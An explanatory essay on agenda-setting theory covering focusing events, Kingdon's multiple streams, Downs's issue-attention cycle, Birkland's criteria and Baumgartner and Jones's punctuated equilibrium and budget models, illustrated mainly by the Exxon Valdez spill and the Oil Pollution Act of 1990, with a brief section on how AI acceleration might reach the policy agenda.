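# Focusing events, punctuated equilibrium and sudden shifts in government attention

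## What agenda-setting research asks, and the terms it uses

Agenda-setting research is a branch of political science that studies why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. In this literature, the agenda is the short list of problems that are getting serious attention from officials at a given time. Much of the research tries to explain a recurring pattern in which a government does little about a growing problem for years, then acts soon after a single event.

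American law on oil spills followed this pattern. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congressional committees had worked since 1975 on a single law to settle who pays for such spills, but no version had become law. Seventeen months after the accident, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The final votes were 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House, according to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) credits public outrage over the visible damage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock.

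The risk of a spill had hardly changed that night. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which the state set up to investigate the wreck, concluded that the danger had grown for nearly two decades and called the wreck "an accident waiting to happen". Studies for the commission estimated that a catastrophic spill would occur once in about 11,600 tanker transits, or about every 13 years. Tankers had crossed the sound safely more than 8,700 times before the Exxon Valdez sailed, and the commission found that this record had led to complacency.

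So attention changed and the risk did not, although specialists had never dropped the subject. Jones (1989), who chaired the House committee that handled the bill, reports in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* that his committee approved a version in every Congress from 1975 on, and that the full House did so in five of those Congresses. Eight days before the ship hit the reef, Jones introduced the bill that became the Act. A later history by NOAA holds that comprehensive bills generated little interest before 1989, which is hard to square with that record. The specialists could not agree on whether federal law should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds. People who worked on the Act told Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, that this dispute had stalled the effort and that the spill supplied the push to get past it. The final law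 left the state rules in place.

### Attention as a scarce resource

Officials usually have more information than they can use. In *The Politics of Attention*, the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner (2005) start from this observation and ask which of the many problems facing policymakers on any given day get attention, and why. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a chapter of a textbook on policy theory, writes that decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others.

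Governments partly overcome this limit by dividing the work. Committees, agencies and their expert contacts handle many subjects at the same time, which political scientists call parallel processing. Presidents, cabinets and party leaders, who make the top-level decisions, can handle only one or a few subjects at once, which is called serial processing. A bill can remain with committees and agencies for years, but it needs these leaders' time to become law, and the oil-spill bill repeatedly failed to get enough of it. The House passed a version in September 1977, but the Senate did not pass its own until October 1978, ten days before the session ended and too late for the two chambers to reconcile their texts.

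Two years later a rival problem, hazardous waste, got in the way. The House passed an oil-spill bill in September 1980 by 288 votes to 11, with a parallel scheme for hazardous waste attached. By then the toxic dump at Love Canal, in New York State, had drawn Congress's attention to waste. Supporters of the oil bill tried to attach it to the faster-moving waste law, but House and Senate negotiators took it out after Senate leaders promised to deal with oil in the next Congress. Those leaders then lost their majority. Congressman Jones adds, with some bitterness, that the waste law even took the oil fund's nickname, "Superfund". Congress had room for only one such law that autumn, although nobody in this episode had decided that oil spills mattered less than before.

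Scarcity also affects how hard a government looks for problems. The Comparative Agendas Project, a research network that tracks what governments attend to, describes a "paradox of search" in Baumgartner and Jones's later work. Policymakers who do not look for problems will miss some that need action, but if they search thoroughly they will almost certainly find new ones, each of which could lead to another government programme. An official who already has too much to do, or who wants a smaller government, therefore has a reason to search less.

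### Conditions and problems, indicators and events

The political scientist John Kingdon distinguished between a condition, which people live with, and a problem, which they believe the government should do something about. On Cairney's reading of Kingdon, a condition becomes a problem only if a solution is also available. The usual example is poverty in the United States, which became a public issue in the 1960s although poor people's circumstances had not worsened. Officials had stopped seeing it as private misfortune and started seeing it as something a government programme could reduce. A training sheet from Cochrane, the network that reviews medical evidence, lists ways that people come to see a condition as a problem. They may compare it with an ideal or with another country's performance, or they may place it in a different category.

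Officials learn about conditions partly through indicators, which are measures that show a problem growing, such as a death rate. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of opioid addiction in the United States, where doctors began to report rising deaths in the early 2000s and policymakers paid more attention as the figures changed. The text also warns that officials ignore many such changes, and that interest groups and agencies pick the numbers that help proposals they already favour.

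Indicators also depend on what people choose to count. The British government draws the poverty line at 60 per cent of national median income, while the World Bank, at the time Cairney wrote, used two dollars a day. Britain measured unemployment by counting people who were out of work and claiming unemployment benefit. From the 1980s the government narrowed the rules on who could claim, so the total could fall without anyone finding a job. The choice of what to count can also change policy. American civil rights law changed a good deal once statistical evidence about a whole selection process could replace proof that a particular person had intended to discriminate.

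A focusing event is, roughly, a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time and that moves a problem up the agenda. Unlike an indicator, it happens at a particular time. People still argue about what an event means. After the Los Angeles riots of 1992, for example, commentators variously blamed police racism, weak immigration controls, failed welfare programmes and a "poverty of values". But an event such as an oil spill on a coastline puts more pressure on officials to respond than an indicator such as a transit count.

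Even so, a dramatic event does not guarantee government action. The Argo Merchant leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket while the oil-spill bill was before Congress, which prompted new work on the bill. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, about six times as much as the Exxon Valdez, and the Ixtoc I well blew out in the Bay of Campeche in 1979. None of the three spills brought the comprehensive law. It is therefore safer to call an event a potential focusing event until its effect on the agenda is known.

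### From attention to law, and how researchers measure each stage

Getting a problem onto the agenda is different from getting a law passed. Kingdon distinguishes the governmental agenda, which is the list of subjects that officials are taking seriously, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of those up for an active decision. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, treats adoption as a further phase with its own obstacles, such as vetoes and party bargaining, and implementation as another phase after that.

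Researchers cannot measure attention directly, so they count things that reflect it. News stories show what editors judged worth covering. To learn the public's priorities, pollsters ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Few people name more than one or two, so an issue can worry nearly everyone and still barely register in the answers. Committee hearings show where legislators spent their working time. The number of bills introduced shows members' interest, but introducing a bill takes very little effort, and the member may expect it to fail. Statutes and budget changes, by contrast, show what a government has committed itself to.

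Someone who studied oil spills with only one of these measures would get the history badly wrong. Hearings and bills show that the subject was on the congressional agenda throughout 1975 to 1989, but Congress passed no comprehensive statute until 1990. Funding followed a different pattern. A 1970 law authorised a federal clean-up fund of $35 million, but the fund never held more than about $24 million and was down to $7.3 million by June 1989. In 1986 Congress enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for a new fund, but collection could not begin until a liability law was passed, and until then the tax raised nothing.

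Votes, too, can come apart from attention. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007) would be easy to guess wrong from its title.

That study examined how members of the US Congress voted after five disasters, including the Exxon Valdez spill. Congress voted on new risk regulation soon after each one, but on average representatives were less likely to support the bills linked to the disasters, so an event can prompt a vote without increasing support.

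Researchers disagree about how often public attention leads to policy change. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public seldom stays interested long enough to see a reform through. Baumgartner and Jones answer that peaks in the creation and reorganisation of government bodies have generally coincided with peaks of public concern in Gallup polls. Cairney's account suggests that both claims can be true, because an agency founded during a burst of concern keeps working after the public loses interest, which a researcher looking only at polls from ten years later would miss.

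### Where AI acceleration fits

AI acceleration means a rapid speed-up in AI progress caused by AI systems doing a growing share of the research that improves them. If a system can write much of the code and run many of the experiments for its successor, the successor may arrive sooner and do more of the work on the system after that.

Such a speed-up would first appear in indicators. Scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) would climb faster, systems would finish longer tasks without help, and people inside AI companies would do less of the research themselves. There may be no single day when the speed-up starts, and a higher score does not itself hurt anyone. A rising death rate is plainly bad, but many officials will see rising benchmark scores as good news, so somebody has to persuade them that the scores are a sign of a problem.

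The numbers alone might put AI acceleration on the agenda, or officials might treat it as a background condition until some event forced them to pay attention. The oil-spill history suggests that an event could also put a neighbouring problem on the agenda, as Love Canal did, and take up officials' time. Framing may matter too. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI influenced the congressional agenda when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

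Each kind of evidence on this question has limits. Case histories show who did what between an event and a law, but writers tend to pick the events that mattered. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article on the law's origins, pairs Love Canal, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez each with the statute that followed. Such a list leaves out disasters without a matching statute, such as the Amoco Cadiz oil spill. Budget statistics also cover the quiet years, so researchers can use them to measure how often policy jumps, but they reveal little about why a given jump happened.

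Causes are easier to identify in a natural experiment, where circumstances expose some places or officials to an event but not others. The result still concerns that kind of event, so applying it to AI requires an argument by analogy. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which officials receive a message. This makes the cause clear, but the outcome is often as small as a reply, which is much less than passing a statute. Opinion surveys record what people say when asked about a subject, which may have little to do with what they would raise themselves. The political record on AI in 2026 is the most direct evidence available, but it is a single unfinished case in which indicators and incidents reach officials together, so it is hard to tell which of them officials responded to.

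## Theories of windows and events: Kingdon, Downs and Birkland

Kingdon started his model from a 1972 article by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen on how organisations make choices. In their "garbage can" model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding exist more or less separately. They rejected the idea that an organisation first identifies a problem, then compares solutions and then picks one. Someone may have a favourite solution and look for a problem to use it on, while someone else has a grievance and looks for a meeting at which to air it. What the organisation decides depends a good deal on which problems, solutions, people and occasions turn up together.

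Kingdon applied this idea to the US federal government in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy. Birkland notes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that Kingdon built his categories from these interviews rather than setting out hypotheses to test. Researchers have since used the model to study many other fields and countries.

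### Three streams and a window

In Kingdon's model, three streams of activity run through a political system at the same time, each largely without regard to the others.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want officials to treat as problems. Indicators, focusing events and feedback draw officials' attention to these conditions. Feedback is information about how existing programmes are working, such as an evaluation or a series of complaints.

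The policy stream consists of proposals that analysts, academics, officials and lobbyists draft and debate, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. Most are never adopted. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), as summarised by Signé, expect a proposal to do better if it fits prevailing values, its cost is acceptable and specialists can show that it is feasible.

The politics stream covers elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organised interests and the national mood. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines the mood as what elected officials think the public wants, so officials can act on the mood even when they are wrong about what the public wants.

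A policy window is a short period in which someone can join a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics. The oil-spill law illustrates this well because the three parts arrived separately. A bill was already before Congress when the wreck changed the problem stream overnight and public anger changed the politics. If drafting had started only in April 1989, Congress would have had to work out the whole scheme before attention faded.

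Policy entrepreneurs do this joining, which Kingdon called coupling. They invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for the chance to attach it to a problem. After a disaster, Birkland writes, they argue that an existing policy has failed and that their own proposal would have prevented or reduced the harm. His main example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The political right had wanted many of its provisions on criminal law and intelligence gathering for years.

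Signé collects several examples from later research of entrepreneurs who do more than wait. Valin and Huitema (2023) found that experts in European Union water policy kept revising their technical advice until it was also politically workable. Johannesson and Qvist (2020) describe entrepreneurs who keep opponents out of the preparatory work, or who present a reform in small steps so that decision-makers commit before they can see the full size of the change. Knaggård (2015) adds the "problem broker", who tries to get a condition recognised as a public problem and leaves the solution to others.

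Kingdon mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda, so Herweg and colleagues (2015) divided the window in two. Entrepreneurs join a problem to a policy and produce a proposal during the agenda window, then try to get it adopted during the decision window, when vetoes and party numbers matter much more. Øvald (2024) revised this again, arguing that the agenda window usually yields only a commitment to act, so the real bargaining comes later and involves different people. The oil-spill bill, which passed the House several times without becoming law, fits the two-window version quite well.

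Windows close for several reasons. News coverage shifts to other subjects and the damaged place recovers. Officials may pass a measure, and people then assume that the government has dealt with the problem. Some proposals turn out to be unconstitutional or to have no chance of a majority. Opponents who prefer existing policy can also delay action until people lose interest, without having to win the argument. Birkland gives the example of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, which responds to school shootings by objecting to hasty decisions and to anyone who would "exploit a tragedy for political gain".

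The streams may be less separate than Kingdon supposed. One lobby group may collect the statistics, draft the bill and pay for the campaign. Khanal and colleagues (2025), in Signé's summary, call the large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they work in all three streams at once and so depend less on a window opening. The model also does not easily explain policy areas that barely change for decades. Baumgartner and Jones addressed this problem with the idea of a policy monopoly, a closed group that controls both how people understand an issue and who decides it.

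### Kingdon's three kinds of focusing event

Kingdon thought that indicators often need "a little push" before officials notice them. He wrote that this push can come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a machine that combines X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. It came to represent the way high-technology equipment was driving up the cost of medicine. People already had a vague sense that this was happening, and the scanner gave them a concrete example. He concluded that symbols reinforce changes already under way and seldom start them.

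Kingdon took a similar view of disasters, which he thought needed an "accompaniment". This could be an idea that people already held, or a second event of the same kind. One plane crash may look like a fluke, but two close together look like a trend. Every mention of aviation accidents in his transport interviews came in 1979. A Boeing 727 had collided with a small aircraft over San Diego in late 1978, and a DC-10 crashed in Chicago the following year.

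Harm can also be concentrated in a single event. An airliner crash kills many people at one time and place, whereas road accidents kill a few at a time all over the country. Aviation is therefore more prone to focusing events than driving, even though flying is safer.

If Kingdon is right about accompaniments, a disaster explains the timing of a government's action better than its content. The Patriot Act would not have passed in October 2001 without the attacks, but they did not determine its provisions.

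### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs wrote twelve years before Kingdon, and he was interested in the public more than in officials. Pollution had suddenly become a leading concern in the United States, and he asked how long that would last. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm over most domestic "crises" follows a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, more than it follows any change in real conditions. The cycle has five stages:

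1. In the pre-problem stage the condition exists and may already be severe. Experts and campaigners are worried, but most of the public pays no attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm come next. Some crisis alerts the public, and people are frightened but also confident that society can solve the problem if it tries hard enough. Downs thought this confidence characteristically American, since it assumed that no fundamental change in society would be necessary.
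3. People then realise the cost of significant progress.
4. Public interest gradually declines.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", a phrase that the policy scholar Matthew Cahn quotes from Downs.

In the third stage, people learn that the solution they backed in the second will take a great deal of money and, worse, sacrifices from large groups. Often the cause of the problem also benefits millions of people. Cars cause smog, for example, but people like to drive. Some people then get bored, some decide that nothing can be done, and some assume that the government is dealing with the problem.

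A disaster can itself make action harder to afford. In *Defocusing Disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) built an economic model in which a climate disaster makes climate risk more salient, so people see a larger return from cutting emissions. The disaster also destroys output and leaves the government with a reconstruction bill, so there is less money for everything else. In the model, more attention does not necessarily lead to more policy, a result the economists present as contrary to the focusing-events literature. Such a model can show that the lack of money might cancel out the effect of greater attention, but not how often this happens.

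Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, objected that Downs left it unclear whether the public realises the costs before or after the government acts. The order affects how pessimistic his theory is. If the public realises the costs first, the reform fails as enthusiasm fades, but if the government acts first, a law or an agency is already in place by the time people lose interest. Peters and Hogwood's study of federal agencies found much the same pattern as Baumgartner and Jones did, with reorganisation peaking during public concern or just after it, which suggests that governments often act in time. Founding an agency is easier than solving the problem, though, so Downs could accept the finding and still expect little progress.

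### Birkland's criteria

Like Downs, Birkland thought that events cause a burst of alarm which then fades, but he also thought the burst could leave lasting changes. To find out when it does, he needed a definition that researchers could apply consistently, and Kingdon's three kinds of event were too loose for that. He kept disasters, but in 2019 he proposed dropping the other two, symbols and personal experience, because neither happens at a definite time and place. He argued that people in politics produce symbols constantly, and that a legislator's personal experience is better understood as a motive.

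DeLeo and colleagues quote the definition from his 1997 book. A potential focusing event meets these criteria:

- It is sudden. An earthquake gives no warning and a hurricane gives a few days. Birkland treated a flu pandemic as a different kind of disaster, because experts can anticipate it.
- It is relatively rare. He later added that events which become frequent may stop focusing attention at all.
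- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future. An accident that kills nobody can therefore qualify.
- The actual or possible harm falls mainly on a definable area or "community of interest", meaning people with something in common other than where they live.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Nobody has a head start in deciding how to present it. A protest march fails for a related reason, since its organisers can plan it to their own advantage.

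Birkland wrote "potential" because none of these criteria involves the agenda. He describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning it explains events after the fact. He proposed looking at the two years after the event, but allowed that some effects come and go much faster and others take longer. The Oil Pollution Act falls within this two-year period.

In his statistical work, Birkland recorded how many people an event killed, how much property it damaged and how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured how much the agenda grew. He did not examine what people said about the event, and he came to see this as a serious gap.

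### What Birkland changed in 2019

In his earlier books, Birkland assumed a fairly simple sequence. An event does harm, and officials have to respond. They investigate, learn which policy failed and repair it. The event was supposed to clarify causes, leaving fewer possible explanations and making a remedy easier to choose. In 2019 Birkland called this account mechanistic and "at best incomplete".

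Birkland now thinks his main mistake was to treat greater attention as if it meant less ambiguity. People who work in disaster-prone fields already know most of what they could learn from the next disaster, and outsiders can interpret the same event in many ways. The September 11 hijackers got weapons past airport checks and entered cockpits that did not lock. Congress legislated on passenger screening and cockpit doors, but Birkland found that the attacks also revived a remarkably wide range of other proposals, including better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport staff. Hardly any of these ideas were new, and even the method of attack was familiar to specialists.

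Birkland's second example is school shootings. After two students killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded violence prevention. Congress responded with harsher penalties and funds for school security. Birkland argues that it chose these measures because few others were available, and that learning had little to do with it. The federal government does not run schools, the Constitution limits what it can do about video games, and the gun lobby blocked gun control.

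Large events also become symbols. People use the name of a disaster, such as Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, as shorthand for something bigger, and each side gives the name the meaning that helps its own cause. This is awkward for Birkland, who had separated events from symbols to get a clean definition. He answers that the event comes first and sets off the symbols. That seems fair for a hurricane, but it means that a researcher cannot explain an event's effect on policy from deaths and damage alone.

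He also suggests that an unambiguous event might make reform harder, because compromise needs some vagueness and people who can see exactly what an event implies for them may refuse to compromise. He thinks the long series of American mass shootings may be an example, though he does not test the idea.

### Does the concept predict anything?

If an event counts as focusing only once the agenda has moved, the claim that focusing events move the agenda is true by definition and predicts nothing. *How happenings do (not) turn into events*, an article on how the American and Dutch public spheres dealt with September 11, raises a similar complaint about research on populist parties. It argues that Kriesi and Pappas define the economic crisis as a series of dates after which there either is or is not an effect, without explaining how a crisis produces an effect.

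Birkland's criteria avoid this circularity, at least formally. A researcher can apply most of them on the day of the event, before anyone knows what Congress will do. The list will therefore include events that came to nothing, which researchers can compare with those that had an effect to see what distinguishes them. According to Signé, Birkland's 1998 work points to existing public interest in the subject, clear causes and harms, and organised groups ready to mobilise. DeLeo and colleagues add the suddenness and severity of the event, how people frame it, and the institutions that already govern the field.

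In his 2019 paper, Birkland also predicts that the range of explanations and proposals will widen immediately after an event and then shrink over time, and that only a fraction will get as far as a decision. His earlier theory implied the reverse, since an event that brought causes into focus should narrow the debate from the start. Researchers could test which is right by counting the proposals made in the weeks after a set of disasters.

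So the circularity objection does not refute the concept, but forecasting is harder to defend. Framing, one of the conditions on the list, takes shape only after the event, so a prediction that depends on it cannot be made beforehand. Very similar events can also get very different amounts of attention. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* introduces *Catching Fire in the News*, a 2026 book by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and three co-authors. Police in the United States kill many unarmed Black men every year, and almost none of these deaths gets nearly as much coverage as George Floyd's did in 2020. Boydstun mentions the shocking video but sees nothing different in the underlying nature of the case. If she is right, a forecaster cannot tell from the type of event which one will get heavy coverage.

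Birkland concedes that the choice of cases is another weakness. Scholars tend to study what he calls "domains prone to disaster", where events have already mattered. He suggests also looking for events that had less effect than expected, such as a hurricane or a school shooting that moved the agenda less than an earlier one of the same size. Such cases would test the theory more rigorously than another study of the Exxon Valdez.

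### The revision for long crises

COVID-19 posed the opposite problem, because it moved the agenda without meeting most of the criteria. DeLeo, Birkland and two colleagues checked it against the 1997 definition. The pandemic was harmful and fairly rare, but it was not sudden for American officials, who had weeks of warning. It also covered the whole world, and public health officials knew about the virus at least a week before the general public did.

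To measure its effect, they counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record, which reports what members say on the floor of Congress, for each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then compared the counts with worldwide case numbers for six diseases or outbreaks. They estimated that an increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases raised entries in the Congressional Record by almost 70 per cent and *Times* stories by more than 300 per cent, but they seem to have read the coefficients directly as percentages. In a standard negative binomial regression, the type of model they used, the coefficient of 0.706 for Congress would mean that entries roughly doubled, and the rise for the *Times* would be far larger than they report. The estimates rest on about nine months of pandemic data, so their direction is more trustworthy than their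 size.

For avian influenza, an increase of only about eight human cases was associated with a 32 per cent rise in congressional mentions, but with no clear change in the newspaper's coverage. Congress was apparently responding to what the disease might become.

DeLeo and colleagues concluded that indicators and focusing events belong on a continuum. A measure that climbs quickly enough can hit the agenda much as a plane crash does. They think that people following COVID-19 paid little attention to individual case counts and noticed milestones such as 100,000 deaths, until the whole pandemic came to look like one event. Their typology sorts crises by how fast the indicators build up and how long the effects last:

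| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last several months to more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators build up gradually | Most Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s. US policymakers take little notice. | Avian influenza. Policymakers have time to prepare and adjust existing policies. |
| Indicators build up rapidly | SARS, most natural disasters and terrorist attacks. Attention jumps and then fades, with limited learning. | COVID-19. Attention persists and several windows open, at first mostly for relief measures. |

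The idea that a long crisis can open several windows adds to Kingdon's theory, since a policy entrepreneur who misses the first chance may get another. But Congress used its early chances in 2020 almost entirely for relief and emergency funding, and passed little to help prevent the next pandemic.

The typology is better at sorting past crises than at anticipating new ones. It has no fixed threshold between gradual and rapid, and a disease can move from one row to the other in weeks. Scholars disagree on where to put COVID-19. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an article on creeping crises, classifies crises by how quickly they begin and end, and lists the pandemic among those that do both slowly. Its placement depends largely on whether one dates its beginning to the years of warnings about pandemics or to the first cases. The bottom-left cell, which links short, sudden events to limited learning,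 is also hard to reconcile with the accompanying history, which cites the Exxon Valdez and September 11 as events that brought substantial change.

### Narrative numbing

People's response to an event may also depend on what else they have been through. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for eighteen hurricanes over a one-year period, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Public interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The proposed explanation is that the pandemic brought so much information, misinformation and political polarisation that events, and the stories policy entrepreneurs tell about them, lost some of their power.

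The drop in searches is interesting, but it is not enough to show that the pandemic caused it. Hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in where they land, and with only six in each group, one or two famous storms could account for much of the difference. Comparing periods also cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from that of other changes in the same years, such as where people go for news. Birkland's rarity criterion suggests that people may instead be searching less because severe storms have become familiar.

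Moreover, searches measure public curiosity, and Congress could hold as many hearings on a storm as before even if fewer people search for it. If the numbing is real, it should matter most where change depends on public anger to overcome organised opposition, as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill. It should matter less where officials and specialists already want to act and need only a place on the agenda.

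## The punctuated equilibrium model and its test in budget data

Kingdon, Downs and Birkland mostly explain what happens once an issue attracts attention. Baumgartner and Jones wanted a theory that also explained the decades when little happens. For their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, they tracked news coverage and congressional activity on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco over many years. Policy on these subjects barely changed for long periods, then changed greatly in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

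### How a policy monopoly holds and breaks

A policy monopoly needs an institution responsible for a subject and a policy image that justifies leaving that institution in charge. A policy image is the mixture of fact and emotional appeal through which people understand a policy. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that the image behind a monopoly usually appeals to a core political value and is simple enough to explain to anyone. Civilian nuclear power in the United States once had an image of economic progress and technical expertise, which gave outsiders little reason to interfere.

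While the image lasts, complaints go to the monopoly's specialists, who make small adjustments or none, so policy stays close to where it was. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat.

The monopoly is in danger when a rival image catches on. Opponents of nuclear power talked about accidents and environmental damage, and people who had left the subject to engineers began to feel entitled to a say in it. The change can be quick. Americans had welcomed pesticides as a marvel of modern technology, and Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, return to the 1993 data on how the press covered them. On average, 93 per cent of each year's articles were favourable before 1957, and 29 per cent from then on. They chose 1957 by looking at the series, which makes a statistical test of the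 difference too easy to pass, but the gap is so wide that a test is hardly needed. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which people usually credit with turning Americans against pesticides, came out in 1962, five years after the coverage had turned.

Critics of a policy can also take it to a different venue, meaning another institution with some authority over the subject. The American system has many venues because Congress, the courts, the federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. A campaign that fails in Washington may succeed in a state legislature, and vice versa. This division of power usually protects existing policy, since a reform needs the agreement of so many people. But once a subject attracts public attention, the same division also lets in many new participants, who tend to want change.

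At that point the feedback can turn positive, and each change makes further change more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of federal crime policy. Until the late 1960s the federal government did fairly little about crime. Then press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans naming crime as the country's most important problem rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising too, but they put more weight on people's growing sense of insecurity. They do not claim to know whether the press, the public or Congress moved first, since each was reacting to the others.

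After 1968 the three measures diverged, and specialists again handled crime policy. The new law and the larger budget remained, so policy settled at a new level.

The two kinds of feedback alternate partly because committees and agencies work on many issues in parallel, while top leaders take up issues serially, one at a time. Baumgartner and Jones took this distinction from Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations decide when they cannot consider everything, a condition he called bounded rationality. The specialists in committees and agencies mostly make small adjustments. An issue usually reaches top leaders after new people have become interested in it and begun to describe it differently, so leaders tend to take it up when a large change is easiest.

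A focusing event can start this process, but Baumgartner and colleagues do not think one is necessary. They compare policy to a laboratory sandpile. If someone drops grains on it slowly and steadily, most of the landslides are small and a few are huge, although every grain is the same size. On this view, the last incident before a reform may be ordinary.

### Why small adjustments should produce a bell curve

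To find out how common this pattern is, Jones and Baumgartner turned in 2005 from case histories to budgets.

They were arguing against incrementalism, the theory that officials start from last year's budget and adjust it slightly. Charles Lindblom and Aaron Wildavsky, its best-known proponents, had sensible reasons for expecting this. Officials can easily reverse a small mistake, they like to know what to expect, and overlapping institutions push them towards compromise. Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write the theory as an equation:

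P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t)

Here P(t) is this year's policy, for example a programme's budget, P(t−1) is last year's, and e(t) is a random adjustment. The change from one year to the next is therefore e(t). If e(t) is the sum of many small, independent influences, the central limit theorem implies that it will roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), even if the separate influences do not. Over many years, most changes should be close to the average, moderate ones fairly common, and very large ones very rare.

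Budgets also grow with the economy, so Jones and Baumgartner add a growth term:

P(t) = P(t−1) + kP(t−1) + e(t)

Dividing by P(t−1) shows that the percentage change each year is a constant, k, plus a random part. The typical American programme has grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1947. This growth moves the centre of the bell curve from zero to 4 per cent without changing its shape.

Neither equation explains where the adjustment comes from. Jones and Baumgartner suppose that a careful official would combine several indicators into an index:

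L(t) = w₁I₁(t) + w₂I₂(t) + … + wₙIₙ(t) + g(t)

Each I is an indicator, each w is the weight that the official gives it, and g(t) is random error. The official then changes policy in proportion to the index:

P(t) − P(t−1) = cL(t) + j(t)

The constant c converts the units of the index into the units of policy, and j(t) is another random error. Legislators do something similar, without writing it down, when they read their mail, talk to constituents and guess who might stir up opposition.

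To see what such an official would produce, Jones and Baumgartner generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators. They transformed each indicator differently, for example by raising it to the fifth power, so that none followed a bell curve. The equally weighted sum of the five did not differ significantly from a bell curve in a statistical test.

They conclude that incrementalism yields a bell curve only if officials respond in proportion to a broad set of signals. This assumption was hidden, and people with limited attention rarely respond that way.

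### Fixating on one indicator

Jones and Baumgartner think that officials usually focus on one indicator and neglect the others. Errors build up in whatever officials are not watching, until they can no longer ignore the errors and have to catch up. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern of under-reacting to most signals and over-reacting to a few "disproportionate information processing". One of their examples is Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused prisoners. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until the press published photographs.

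In this invented example, a government watches five indicators of a problem and acts when their weighted index passes 5. Four indicators stand at 1 and the fifth stands at 10. With equal weights of 0.2, the index is (4 × 0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8, so the government does not act. Then a vivid event draws attention to the fifth indicator, raising its weight to 0.8 and lowering the other weights to 0.05 each. The index is now (4 × 0.05 × 1) + (0.8 × 10) = 8.2, and the government acts, although all five indicators have the same values as before.

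With equal weights, the fifth indicator would have had to rise from 10 to more than 21 before the government acted. Fixating on one indicator can also lead officials to neglect a problem. If they had given the 0.8 weight to one of the four quiet indicators instead, the index would have been only 1.45, about half its value under equal weights.

Jones and Baumgartner ran their simulation again with a weight of 0.8 on one indicator and 0.05 on each of the other four. This time the result was leptokurtic, with more very small and very large values than a bell curve and fewer moderate ones. They admit that they have no theorem for the general claim and are relying on the simulation.

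The lack of a theorem matters because fixation with constant weights only stops the other indicators from averaging out extreme values; it does not create them. An official who watched a single indicator that followed a bell curve would produce a bell curve of policy changes, as Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge when they call such an official lucky. The more general source of sudden change in their account is a shift in the weights, as in the example above. Their simulation keeps the weights fixed, so it leaves out the part of the theory that a vivid event would trigger.

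### Institutional friction

Even an official who weighs everything sensibly has to get a decision through an institution. Jones and Baumgartner count the costs of finding information, reaching agreement and carrying the agreement out, as well as the cost of failing to notice that a decision is needed. They start with an imaginary government that has no such costs:

R = bS

S is the strength of the signal from outside, R is the size of the response, and b is the ratio between them. A fixed cost, C, makes the government ignore weak signals:

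R = bS − C

Above that threshold the response still rises in a straight line. Jones and Baumgartner find a fixed cost unrealistic, because people take the trouble to block a decision only when it is important enough. Beyond some point, moreover, politicians may join the winning side and push for more than the signal justifies. So they let the cost interact with the signal:

R = bS × C

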